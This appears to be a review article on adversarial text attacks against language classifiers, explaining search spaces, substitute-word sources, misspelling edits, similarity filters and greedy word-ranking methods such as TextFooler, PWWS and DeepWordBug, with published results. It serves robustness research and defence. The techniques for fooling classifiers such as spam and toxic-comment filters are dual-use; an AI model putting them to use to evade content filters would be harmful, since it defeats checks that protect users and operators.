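# Evolutionary and heuristic search for adversarial text attacks on language classifiers

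## What a text adversarial example is and why finding one is a search problem

A text adversarial example is a passage reworded slightly so that a language model gives a wrong answer about it, while a person still reads the same meaning. Researchers look for such passages mainly to test classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, such as spam filters and toxic-comment detectors. They call the program under test the victim model. A classifier that is accurate on ordinary test data may still fail when a word or two changes, and an attack is a systematic search for such failures.

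In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) attacked a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The model labelled one review, which described "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors", as negative with 78.0% confidence. The attack changed five of the review's forty words, replacing "terrible" with "horrific" twice and with "horrifying" once, "considered" with "regarded", and "kids" with "youngsters". The model then labelled the review positive with 59.8% confidence, although a reader would still see it as negative.

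### Why the methods for images fail on words

Work on adversarial examples began with images. In the best-known case, which the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces, a classifier labels a picture of a panda "gibbon" after a change that no viewer notices. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, produced such pictures in one step. They computed the gradient of the model's error with respect to every pixel, which tells whether brightening or darkening that pixel makes the error larger. Then they moved every pixel by the same tiny amount ε in the harmful direction:

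x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the error at x)

They set ε to 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The perturbation works because many tiny changes add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the output shifts by ε·m·n. With 100,000 inputs and an average weight of 0.01, the output shifts by 7, although no input moves by more than 0.007.

A word can't be changed by a tiny amount, such as 0.007, the way a pixel value can. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) identifies two difficulties: it is unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences, and gradients can't be computed with respect to discrete inputs. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) observes that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable. A small edit can also change what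 a text means, whereas altering single pixels doesn't turn a picture of a cat into a picture of something else, as *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) notes. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of replacing "she" with "he" to fool a model that identifies gender. This replacement changes the correct answer along with the model's answer, so it doesn't show that the model made a mistake.

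Word embeddings are lists of numbers that place words of similar use near one another. Alzantot and colleagues reject the workaround of taking the gradient step in that space and then moving to the nearest real word. It still assumes that a reader won't notice when every word is replaced by a neighbour, and swaps made without regard to syntax produce odd sentences. The remaining option is to pick a few words and a replacement for each from a finite list. Zang and colleagues therefore treat the attack as combinatorial optimisation, the search for the best combination among very many.

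### The four parts of an attack

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) presented *TextAttack*, a software library that reimplements 16 published attacks, and described each attack by the same four parts. A goal function checks whether the attack has succeeded, which means producing any wrong label in an untargeted attack or a particular wrong label in a targeted one. A transformation generates the allowed changes, such as swapping a word for a thesaurus entry or misspelling it, and each replacement word or spelling is called a substitute. Constraints are yes-or-no tests that a changed text must pass, such as a minimum similarity to the original. The search method determines which changed texts to try and in what order.

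The table breaks down three attacks in this way: the attack by Alzantot and colleagues, TextFooler from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), and the attack by Zang and colleagues.

| Attack | Allowed changes | Main constraints | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues | Near neighbours in an embedding tuned for synonyms | Embedding distance, fit with the context, share of words changed | Genetic algorithm |
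| TextFooler (Jin and colleagues) | Near neighbours in an embedding tuned for synonyms | Embedding distance, part of speech, sentence similarity | Greedy, most important words first |
| Zang and colleagues | Words with the same units of meaning in the HowNet dictionary | Part of speech, share of words changed | Particle swarm |

Any two rows differ in more than the last column, so a higher success rate for one attack does not by itself show that its search method is better. The search space consists of all the changed texts that can be formed with the allowed substitutes and that meet the constraints. Looser constraints make this space larger and so more likely to contain a text that fools the model.

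A goal function that returns only success or failure gives a search nothing to climb. Most attacks therefore rank candidates by a score. For a changed text x′ whose original has the true class y, the usual score is

score(x′) = 1 − p(y | x′)

where p(y | x′) is the probability that the model gives to the true class. In the film review this score rose from 0.220 to 0.598. With two classes the label flips as soon as the score passes 0.5. With three it need not: probabilities of 0.40 for the true class and 0.30 for each of the others give a score of 0.60 and no flip. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) also tried a score built on the gap between the log-probabilities of the true class and its strongest rival, which avoids this mismatch. In its experiments on BERT the choice made no difference.

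A more serious weakness is that the score does not measure whether the true class of x′ is still y. Changing "terrible" to "wonderful" would raise the score considerably while also changing the true class, and only the constraints rule out such an edit.

An attacker needs the model's probabilities to compute the score. With score-based access, the model returns the probability of every class for each input. With label-only access, also called hard-label or decision-based access, it returns only the predicted class. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls this the most restrictive and realistic setting. A search guided by probabilities cannot run there because it has no way to rank the texts that fail to flip the label, as *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) points out for genetic algorithms. With white-box access, the attacker can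 inspect the model's internals but still has to search. HotFlip, an early white-box attack, uses gradients to propose swaps, and the version in TextAttack needs beam search to combine them.

### How large the search space is

Suppose a text has W words and each has T substitutes. Every position then offers T + 1 choices, counting the original word, and the choices multiply. Leaving out the one combination that changes nothing gives the formula in Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*:

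number of changed texts = (T + 1)^W − 1

A sentence of 20 words with three substitutes each has 4^20 − 1 variants, or about 1.1 trillion. Trying them all at a thousand texts a second would take about 35 years. One more substitute per word raises the count to 5^20 − 1, or about 95 trillion. Three substitutes per word is realistic, since Zang and colleagues found an average of between three and four using a thesaurus or a filtered embedding, and 11 to 14 using HowNet. With 11 substitutes per word, the same sentence has about 3.8 × 10^21 variants.

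The formula covers the substitutes before any constraint applies. Many words, such as "the" and "of", have no substitutes, and a limit on the number of changed words shrinks the search space much further. If an attack may change at most 10% of the 20 words, it can alter one or two. With three substitutes for each word, that leaves 20 × 3 single swaps and 190 × 9 double swaps, or 1,770 texts in all, and an attacker could try every one. A limit of 20% leaves 424,995. For a review of 100 words, the length to which Alzantot and colleagues cut their reviews, the same 20% limit leaves about 2 × 10^30. Exhaustive search is infeasible for long texts with loose limits, but sometimes feasible for a short sentence with a strict one.

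### How researchers measure an attack

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs for which the attack finds a changed text that the model misclassifies. The changed text must also satisfy the experiment's rules. For example, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, accept a changed text only if it alters at most 10% of the words, reaches a similarity of 0.9 to the original, and stays within a fixed budget.

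Other papers report after-attack accuracy, the model's accuracy once every successful change has been applied. Each figure follows from the other:

after-attack accuracy = original accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

attack success rate = 1 − (after-attack accuracy ÷ original accuracy)

Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB film reviews from 90.9% to 13.6%. Dividing 13.6 by 90.9 gives 0.150, so the attack succeeded on 85.0% of the reviews that BERT had classified correctly. Morris and colleagues give the same success rate in their re-evaluation of the attack. This rate is easy to confuse with the 77.3-percentage-point fall in accuracy, or with the 86.4% error rate after the attack, which includes the 9.1% of reviews that BERT had already misclassified.

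The effort an attack takes is measured in queries. Each query sends one input to the victim model and reads its output. Yoo and colleagues use the number of queries as a stand-in for running time. Liang and colleagues allow at most 100 queries per text in their main comparison, and Chen and colleagues allow 1,000. Against BERT on short film reviews averaging 20 words, TextFooler made 166 queries on average, a tiny fraction of the trillion texts in the calculation above.

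The perturbation rate is the percentage of words that the attack changed; for the film review it is 5 ÷ 40, or 12.5%. Papers usually average it over successful attempts only, which can make a weak attack look better than it is. On a dataset of Yahoo questions, the full method of Chen and colleagues succeeded on 56.5% of inputs and changed 4.4% of the words, while a cut-down version succeeded on 27.3% and changed 3.4%. The cut-down version has the lower rate because it mostly succeeded on inputs that were already easy to flip.

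Validity is the share of successful adversarial examples that people still give the original label. It is the only one of these measures that requires human readers, and many papers estimate it from a small sample or leave it out.

### The victim models and the datasets

Most experiments from 2018 to 2021 attack one of two kinds of model, LSTMs or BERT. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text word by word and keeps a memory of what it has read. BERT, which Google released in 2018, processes all the words together. Its developers trained it on a large body of general text, and users then fine-tune it for a task. The version that Jin and colleagues attacked has 110 million parameters. BERT is harder to fool, but changing a single word can be enough. Morris and colleagues show a BERT classifier that rates "Perfect performance by the actor" 99% positive, but 100% negative when "Spotless"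 replaces "Perfect".

Both kinds are small and old by the standards of 2026, but researchers still attack them. Liang and colleagues do so alongside two newer language models, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3. Chen and colleagues report success on 44.8% of SST-2 sentences against DistilBERT, a compressed BERT, and on 42.0% against a fine-tuned Qwen2.5. Zang and colleagues had earlier reached 91.2% against BERT on the same dataset, but they could read the model's probabilities and change up to a quarter of the words, so we can infer little from the gap about whether models have become harder to fool.

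Six datasets recur. The lengths below come from Jin and colleagues, except for SST-2, where the source is Zang and colleagues.

| Dataset | What the model must decide | Classes | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Whether a full film review is positive or negative | 2 | 215 |
| Yelp | Whether a customer review is positive or negative | 2 | 152 |
| MR | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 2 | 20 |
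| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 2 | 17 |
| SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither | 3 | 8 |
| AG News | Whether a news item concerns the world, sport, business or science and technology | 4 | 43 |

An attack's success depends a good deal on the length of the text it can change. Alzantot and colleagues succeeded on 97% of IMDB reviews but on only 70% of SNLI pairs, where they could alter only the second sentence. They attributed the difference to length, since the second sentence averaged about nine words and a 25% limit on changes let the attack replace only two of them.

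### A three-word example

In an invented example, a two-class model correctly labels the review "a terrible film" as negative. "Terrible" may become "awful" or "dreadful", "film" may become "movie", and "a" has no substitutes. Excluding the original, that makes 3 × 2 − 1 = 5 changed texts. Each text's score is the probability the model gives to the wrong class, positive.

| Text | Wrong-class probability | Predicted label |
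|---|---|---|
| a terrible film (original) | 0.10 | negative |
| an awful film | 0.30 | negative |
| a dreadful film | 0.25 | negative |
| a terrible movie | 0.20 | negative |
| an awful movie | 0.42 | negative |
| a dreadful movie | 0.61 | positive |

(The change from "a" to "an" is a matter of spelling and does not count as a substitution.)

Only "a dreadful movie" flips the label. With label-only access, an attacker can't tell the other four changed texts apart, because each returns "negative". With score-based access their scores differ, but the attacker can't tell from the scores of single swaps which pair will work. "Dreadful" alone adds 0.15 and "movie" alone adds 0.10, which would predict a score of 0.35 for the two together, but the model gives 0.61. Because swaps interact in this way, the attacker has to try combinations. If their effects simply added up, the attacker could test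 each substitute once and combine the best, which would take 60 queries for the 20-word sentence with three substitutes per word.

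## Which replacement words and characters the search may use

The three-word example provided "awful" and "dreadful" as substitutes for "terrible", and "movie" for "film". An attack on real text needs a rule that produces such a list for any word. This rule determines T in the search-space formula and affects how many texts in that space keep the original meaning. Published attacks use word embeddings, dictionaries of word meanings, language models that fill in blanks, and deliberate misspelling. All of these sources produce some bad substitutes, so most attacks also filter the results.

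### Neighbours in a word embedding

An ordinary word embedding groups words by use, so it puts antonyms as well as synonyms close together. People write about expensive and inexpensive restaurants, for example, in much the same way. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used embedding, as "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". Replacing "expensive" with "cheaper" or "inexpensive" would reverse the meaning of a review.

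Their remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts finished vectors with the help of 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs. It measures the distance between two words as

d = 1 − cosine of the angle between their vectors

so d is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. The procedure then moves the vectors to make the sum of three penalties as small as possible:

- for each antonym pair, max(0, 1 − d), which disappears once the vectors are at right angles
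- for each synonym pair, d itself, which disappears only when the vectors point the same way
- for each pair of words that began as close neighbours (within 0.2), any increase in their distance

An antonym pair that starts at a distance of 0.2 therefore adds 0.8 to the total until the procedure pushes the two apart. The third penalty keeps neighbouring words together, so when a listed word moves, its unlisted neighbours tend to move with it. This also corrected pairs that neither list contained, such as "happiness" and "luck".

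After counter-fitting, the neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The antonyms are gone, but "afford" is a verb and doesn't mean "expensive". The neighbours of "British" now include "London" and "BBC". Mrkšić and colleagues also tested the vectors on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people rated for similarity of meaning. Counter-fitting raised the correlation with the human ratings from 0.41 to 0.58 for GloVe and from 0.69 to 0.74 for Paragram, a stronger embedding. The average human rater's correlation was 0.78. The similarity between "groom" and "bride" and between "dinner" and "breakfast" was still far too high in the counter-fitted Paragram vectors.

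An attack looks up a word's nearest neighbours, within limits on their number and distance. Alzantot and colleagues take the eight nearest within a Euclidean distance of 0.5. For TextFooler, Jin and colleagues take up to 50 with a cosine similarity above 0.7. The version in Morris and colleagues' TextAttack library uses a similarity threshold of 0.5, so two attacks with the same name can have different search spaces.

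Bad substitutes typically come from the wrong sense of a word, because the embedding has one vector per spelling, however many meanings the word has. In one failure that Jin and colleagues report, "testify" replaced "shows" in a sentence about a man who shows ransom money to another man. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, give the example of "broke" replacing "poor" in a description of restaurant service.

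### WordNet synonyms and HowNet sememes

WordNet is a hand-built English thesaurus that groups words by sense. The search can replace a word with any other member of its groups. These are real synonyms, but each is a synonym in one sense only. "Plot" also means a piece of land, so an attack that ignores the sense could turn a film's "terrible plot" into a "terrible patch". Zang and colleagues also point out that WordNet has no synonyms for many words, including proper nouns.

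Zang and colleagues choose replacement words using HowNet, a dictionary that labels each sense of more than 100,000 English and Chinese words with sememes, the smallest units of meaning. The sememes come from a fixed set of about 2,000. One word may replace another if they are the same part of speech and share a sense with exactly the same sememes. Zang and colleagues replace only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. They look words up in their base form and restore the ending afterwards, which finds more substitutes without adding grammatical mistakes.

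The three sources give very different replacements for "pie" in an SST-2 sentence about a woman breaking a pie dish. The embedding gives "tart", "pizza", "apple", "shoemaker", "cake" and "cheesecake". ("Shoemaker" is probably there because "cobbler" can mean either a fruit pie or a person who mends shoes.) WordNet gives none. HowNet gives 63 words, including "cake", "pizza", "cheese", "popcorn", "ham" and, oddly, "break".

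Zang and colleagues argue that words with the same sememes should have the same meaning, but popcorn and pie in the example share sememes and mean different things. Because there are so few sememes for so many words, a shared set often identifies only a category, in this case food. That may be harmless in a sentiment task, where swapping popcorn and pie doesn't change the sentiment. It matters more for the sentence pairs of SNLI. In a case Jin and colleagues describe, "a kid is running" follows from a sentence about a kid in a red hat, but "a girl is running" does not, so replacing "kid" with "girl" changes the correct answer.

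### What longer lists do to the search space

Zang and colleagues counted how many substitutes each source supplied per word on three datasets. The last column below gives the size of the search space for ten words, (T + 1)^10 − 1, where T is the source's average on IMDB.

| Source | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI | Changed texts from ten words (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding with a language-model filter | 3.44 | 3.27 | 3.42 | 3.0 million |
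| WordNet synonyms | 3.55 | 3.08 | 3.14 | 3.8 million |
| HowNet sememes | 13.92 | 10.97 | 12.87 | 547 billion |

The sememe lists are about four times as long as the embedding lists, but with ten words to replace, they make the search space about 184,000 times as large. Including the original word, there are 14.92 choices for each word instead of 4.44, or 3.36 times as many, and 3.36 multiplied by itself across ten words is about 184,000.

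These totals are upper limits, since for a given average the product is largest when every word has the same number of substitutes. Zang and colleagues discard any text with more than 25% of its words changed, which allows at most two changes in a ten-word text. This cap narrows the gap much further, leaving roughly 570 texts with the embedding and 8,900 with sememes, a ratio of about 16.

A ratio of 16 is still a large advantage, and Zang and colleagues credit the longer lists for the high success rates of their sememe attacks. But testing every single-word swap in the ten words takes about 139 queries with sememes, compared with about 34 with the embedding.

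### Masked language models

A masked language model proposes substitutes based on the surrounding sentence, whereas embeddings and dictionaries offer the same ones for a word wherever it appears. It learns to predict words hidden in ordinary text, so for any gap it can return a probability for every word in its vocabulary. BERT is a masked language model before it is fine-tuned as a classifier. Three attacks published in 2020 used masked language models to propose substitutes.

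BAE hides one word at a time and takes BERT's most probable predictions as replacements (the top 50 in the experiments). Because the original word is hidden from BERT, the predictions may not preserve its meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan, who proposed BAE, give the typical example of "the food was good", where BERT may well replace "good" with "bad", which fits the grammar and context but reverses the meaning. They therefore rely on filters to remove such words.

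BAE can also insert a new word beside an existing one. In one example, inserting "lovely", "platform" and "pleasant" into a positive sentence about a film's "delights and surprises" made the BERT classifier label it negative. Against BERT on the MR film reviews, BAE's contextual replacements alone cut accuracy from 85% to 44%, while TextFooler's embedding neighbours cut it to 31%. BAE's insertions alone cut it to 32%, and replacing a word and then inserting another beside it cut it to 19%. BAE's advantage over TextFooler in this test therefore came from adding insertion.

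BERT-Attack leaves the original word in place when BERT predicts replacements for it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) explain why in *BERT-ATTACK*, using the sentence "I like the cat." If "cat" is masked, "dog" is just as likely, but leaving "cat" visible keeps BERT's predictions for that position closer to it. BERT can also produce candidates for every position in a single pass this way, whereas masking requires a new pass for each word.

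Rare words need an extra step, because BERT splits them into shorter pieces. BERT-Attack takes the K best predictions for each piece, forms every combination, and ranks the combinations by the likelihood BERT assigns them. With K = 50, a three-piece word has 125,000 combinations. When the attack skipped such words, BERT's after-attack accuracy on Yelp reviews rose from 5.1% to 7.1%.

On IMDB, BERT-Attack reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy to 11.4% with 454 queries per text, while TextFooler reduced it to 13.6% with 1,134. For sentiment tasks, Li, Ma and colleagues use a dictionary to remove antonyms from BERT-Attack's candidate substitutes, but they concede that some remaining candidates are antonyms or are unrelated to the original word. One of their examples of a successful attack changed "I highly recommend it" to "I inordinately recommend it".

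CLARE, from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, uses RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and allows three edits at each position. It can replace a word, insert one after it, or merge two words into one, as when "New York" becomes "York". A candidate z enters the list only if it passes two tests:

probability of z in the gap > k

similarity of the new text to the original > ℓ

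*A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) gives CLARE's settings as k = 0.005 and ℓ = 0.7. Even this low k allows fewer than 200 words per gap, because the probabilities for a gap add up to 1.

On AG News, CLARE succeeded on 79.1% of texts when it could use all three edits, compared with 68.1% with insertion only, 66.7% with replacement only, and 47.2% with merging only. It can also change words that a fixed embedding lacks. TextFooler could not replace "cybersecurity" because the word is not in its vocabulary, while CLARE proposed "security", "surveillance" and "encryption", among others.

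A fluent insertion can still change the facts. In an example that Li, Zhang and colleagues present as a success, a woman tries a spell "but nothing happened", which CLARE changed to "nothing unexpected happened". The classifier's label for the claim that she grew frustrated when the spell failed then switched from "neutral" to "contradiction". The new label is defensible, because if nothing unexpected happened, the spell may well have worked.

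Attacks from 2026 still use the older sources. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents GAversary, which combines counter-fitted GloVe vectors with gap-filling. It hides a word, estimates from up to four words on each side what vector would belong there, and proposes the words nearest to that estimate. It doesn't check candidates for part of speech or similarity. In the paper's own example, "green grapes" becomes "green apples", which repeats the cat-and-dog problem because the new word suits the context but has a different meaning.

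### Misspelled words

Character-level attacks change a word's spelling instead of replacing the word. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduces DeepWordBug, which ranks words by importance and makes one of four small edits to each of the top-ranked words.

| Original | Swap two letters | Substitute a letter | Delete a letter | Insert a letter |
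|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Taem | Texm | Tem | Tezam |
| Artist | Artsit | Arxist | Artst | Articst |
| Computer | Comptuer | Computnr | Compter | Comnputer |

Such edits work because a word-level model has one vector for each word in its dictionary and a single "unknown" vector for everything else. Gao and colleagues note that a dictionary often holds no more than 50,000 words, while there are 26^7, or about 8 billion, possible strings of seven letters. A random edit therefore almost always produces a string outside the dictionary. A person still reads "Artsit" as "Artist", but the model receives the same input for "Artsit" as for "Comptuer", so whatever the original word contributed to the prediction is lost. For the same reason, the choice of edit made little difference in their tests. Swapping did somewhat worse, but only because a swap counts as two edits and the others count as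 one.

With a budget of 30 edits per text, DeepWordBug's best ranking method removed 68% of a word-level LSTM's accuracy, averaged over eight datasets. That budget was large for short texts. AG News items in that experiment averaged 41 words, so 30 edits could misspell nearly three-quarters of the words in an average item.

But the unknown-word effect can't be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues also attacked a model that reads single characters and has no dictionary of words, and it lost nearly half of its accuracy. BERT splits rare words into pieces, so a misspelling usually reaches it as an odd sequence of familiar fragments.

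*TextBugger* (2018) describes an attack that tries five edits on a word and keeps the one that most reduces the probability of the true class. The first edit deletes a letter and the second swaps two neighbouring letters, both leaving the word's first and last letters unchanged. The third inserts a space inside the word. The fourth replaces a character with a look-alike, such as "0" for "o" or "@" for "a", or with a neighbouring key, such as "n" for "m". The fifth replaces the whole word with a near neighbour in an embedding.

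Character edits do the most harm where exact spelling matters. A person can read past a typo in a sentence, but a link with a wrong letter no longer leads to the same page. *ReinforceBug* (2021) reports that TextBugger changed more than 59% of the words on average, and that it altered 97.67% of the web addresses in a Twitter dataset.

Spelling correction is the natural defence against misspelling attacks. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019), Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton proposed putting a word-recognition model in front of the classifier. The model predicts the intended word and passes on the corrected text, so that "herat" reaches the classifier as "heart". Zang and colleagues cite this work when they say that defenders can often stop misspelling attacks, as do Li, Zhang and colleagues, and both groups built word-level attacks instead.

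Spelling correction can fail when an edited word could have come from several originals, as "Tem" might stand for "Team", "Ten" or "Them". It may also miss an edit that turns one real word into another, such as "from" into "form". It can't undo the replacement of "Perfect" with "Spotless", because both words are spelled correctly.

### Filters for bad substitutes

The simplest filter compares parts of speech. It would reject "afford" as a substitute for "expensive", because one is a verb and the other an adjective, but it lets "testify" replace "shows", since both are verbs. The filter also depends on a program that labels each word correctly. Jin and colleagues report that "A man with headphones is biking" became "A man with headphones is motorcycle", and they point out that "biking" can be a noun as well as a verb. The TextFooler settings in TextAttack are looser and explicitly allow nouns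 and verbs to replace each other.

A second filter uses a language model to score how well a candidate fits the surrounding words. Alzantot and colleagues use it to cut their eight embedding neighbours to the four that fit best. CLARE's probability threshold k serves the same purpose. Removing it raised CLARE's success rate on AG News from 79.1% to 95.7%, but also produced about four times as many new grammatical errors. This filter catches "broke" as a description of restaurant service but can't catch "bad" in place of "good", because the two words are equally fluent.

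The third filter checks whether a change preserves the text's meaning. A sentence encoder, usually Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, turns the original and changed texts into one vector each, and the attack rejects the change if the vectors differ too much. Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler replaced "place" in "melrose place" with "spot" when it used this filter and with "mise" when it didn't. For "expressive", describing faces, it chose "affective" with the filter and "diction" without it.

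The thresholds in different papers are hard to compare. BAE requires a cosine similarity of 0.8. In the TextAttack library, Morris and colleagues set 0.84 for TextFooler and 0.80 for TextBugger, but on a different scale:

angular similarity = 1 − (angle between the vectors ÷ π)

Those limits correspond to cosines of about 0.88 and 0.81. The library also compares only a 15-word window for TextFooler but the entire text for TextBugger. This matters for long inputs, because changing one word in 200 barely changes the whole text's vector.

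The choice of reference text also matters. Jin and colleagues describe comparing each new version with the original text, but their pseudocode for TextFooler compares it with the partly changed text from the previous step. Under the pseudocode's rule, small losses in similarity could add up to a large one even if every step passes the test.

A high similarity score does not guarantee that the meaning has survived. Jin and colleagues found the encoder less sensitive to changes of meaning in sentences of under 20 words, which make up most of SNLI. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's tests, the version of BAE that both replaces and inserts words scored higher on sentence similarity than the version that only replaces them, but human readers found its texts less natural and misjudged their sentiment more often.

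## Greedy, beam and local search

The lists and filters determine which changed texts an attack may use, and the search method determines which of those it tries. Greedy, beam and local search all build a changed text one word at a time, guided by the model's probabilities, so they need score-based access. They differ in how many alternatives they compare before making a change and in whether they can undo one.

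### Greedy search with word importance ranking

The cheapest attacks first work out which words matter most to the model and then change those words in order. The search is greedy in that it takes the best option at each step, without regard to what that choice does to later steps. TextFooler, the attack by Jin and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn, query the model with the shortened text, and compute how much the word mattered.
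2. Sort the words from most to least important, and drop stop words such as "the" and "when".
3. Take the next word on the list, look up its substitutes, and filter them by part of speech and sentence similarity.
4. Put each remaining substitute into the text as it now stands, and query the model.
5. If any substitutes flip the label, choose the one whose text is most similar to the original, and stop.
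6. Otherwise keep the substitute that most lowers the probability of the true class, provided that one of them lowers it at all, and return to step 3.

The search visits each word in the list only once, and the attack fails if it reaches the end without flipping the classifier's prediction.

For a text X with true class y, the importance of a word w in step 1 is the fall in the true class's probability when w disappears:

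importance(w) = p(y | X) − p(y | X without w)

If the deletion alone changes the predicted class to some other class z, TextFooler also counts the rise in the probability of z:

importance(w) = [p(y | X) − p(y | X without w)] + [p(z | X without w) − p(z | X)]

Suppose a model gives a news item 0.60 for "world" and 0.30 for "business", and deleting one word changes these to 0.35 and 0.55. The word's importance is then 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. With only two classes, one class gains what the other loses, so the second formula gives double the first.

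DeepWordBug, the misspelling attack by Gao and colleagues, masks each word instead of deleting it:

importance(w) = p(y | X) − p(y | X with w replaced by "unknown")

The mask keeps the text the same length. Against a word-level model, masking a word also has the same effect as misspelling it, so it shows in advance what the attack would do.

Gao and colleagues proposed three other scores, designed for models that read a text in order. The temporal head score compares the model's output on the text up to and including a word with its output on the text before that word. For "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", it compares the outputs on "This is definitely my favorite" and "This is definitely my". The temporal tail score compares the output on the text from the word onward with the output on the text after it, in this case "favorite restaurant" and "restaurant". The combined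 score adds the two, with an adjustable weight on the tail score.

After the ranking, DeepWordBug misspells words from the top of the list until it has used up its budget of edits. It doesn't query the model again in this stage, so the total number of queries stays proportional to the number of words. But without further queries, it can't stop when the label flips or try a different edit when the first one has no effect.

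Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, introduced PWWS, which takes account of the available substitutes when it ranks the words. A word may matter a great deal to the model and still have no substitute that does any damage. PWWS computes two quantities for each word on the original text:

best drop ΔP(w) = the largest fall in p(y | X) that any single substitute for w achieves

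saliency S(w) = p(y | X) − p(y | X with w masked)

It then multiplies the best drop by a weight that depends on the saliency:

priority(w) = ΔP(w) × e^S(w) ÷ (sum of e^S over all the words)

The weight varies little with saliency. A word with a saliency of 0.30 gets only 1.28 times (e^0.25) the weight of a word with a saliency of 0.05, so the order depends mostly on ΔP, the change in probability caused by each word's best substitute.

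PWWS picks the best substitute for each word based on the original text, then applies these substitutes in order of priority until the label flips. It does not reconsider its choices as the text changes, and it must test every substitute for every word before making its first change. For a 20-word sentence with three substitutes per word, that takes 20 + 60 = 80 queries. TextFooler uses 20 queries to rank the words and then three for each word it reaches.

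PWWS takes its substitutes from WordNet and adds another option for names of people, places and organisations. It can replace a name with the most frequent name of the same type that never occurs in texts of the true class. This swap is effective because the new name points towards another class, but it also changes what the text is about.

### What the ranking contributes

TextFooler produced the following results against BERT, besides the IMDB figures above. The fake-news dataset contains full news articles that the model must label real or fake.

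| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MR | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

Queries per word fall from about eight on MR to five on the fake-news articles, so the total number of queries grows a little more slowly than the length of the text. The fake-news model held up best because, although Jin and colleagues could easily make it label real articles as fake, they found it much harder to make it label fake articles as real.

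To test how much the ranking matters, they chose the words at random instead, keeping the share of changed words the same. BERT's after-attack accuracy rose from 11.5% to 68.3% on MR, from 12.5% to 80.8% on AG News and from 4.0% to 59.2% on SNLI. These results suggest that the ranking accounts for most of the attack's effectiveness.

The experiments of Ren and colleagues seem to support the opposite conclusion. They compared several orders for replacing words, including the order in which the words appear in the text, and used WordNet synonyms throughout.

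| Victim model and dataset | Accuracy before | Text order | Saliency order | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level CNN, IMDB | 86.6% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 5.5% |
| Bidirectional LSTM, IMDB | 84.9% | 3.6% | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| Word-level CNN, AG News | 90.6% | 60.7% | 59.7% | 56.7% |
| LSTM, Yahoo questions | 92.0% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 53.0% |

(A CNN, or convolutional neural network, looks for telling patterns in short runs of neighbouring words or characters.)

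In the PWWS test, ranking words by saliency was no better than working through them from first to last. This differs from TextFooler's result because the stopping rules differed. In the TextFooler test, the random order could change only as many words as the ranked attack had needed, so poor word choices used up the limit. In the PWWS test, an attack could continue until the label flipped, so a poor order added word changes more than it reduced successes. Yoo and colleagues also let a random order continue past that limit, and in 13 of their 15 settings its success rate was less than seven points below that of TextFooler's ranking.

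The extra changes raise the perturbation rate. On IMDB reviews against the CNN, the text order changed 15.1% of the words, the saliency order 14.4%, and PWWS only 3.8%. Ranking words by the effect of their substitutes gave a much less visible attack than ranking them by how much the model relies on them. The advantage was smaller elsewhere, such as against the LSTM on Yahoo questions, where PWWS changed 35.1% of the words and the saliency order 39.8%.

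The best of DeepWordBug's four ranking methods depends on the classifier under attack. The table gives the share of the original accuracy lost with each method, averaged over eight datasets, with a limit of 30 edits per text.

| Ranking | Word-level LSTM | Character-level CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 7% | 11% |
| Temporal head | 44% | 11% |
| Temporal tail | 68% | 32% |
| Combined | 64% | 30% |
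| Masking | 63% | 49% |

The temporal tail score did best against the LSTM, which, unlike the CNN, processes words in order. Against the CNN, masking did best by a wide margin, and the temporal head score did no better than chance. Masking is the safer choice for attackers who don't know what kind of model they are attacking.

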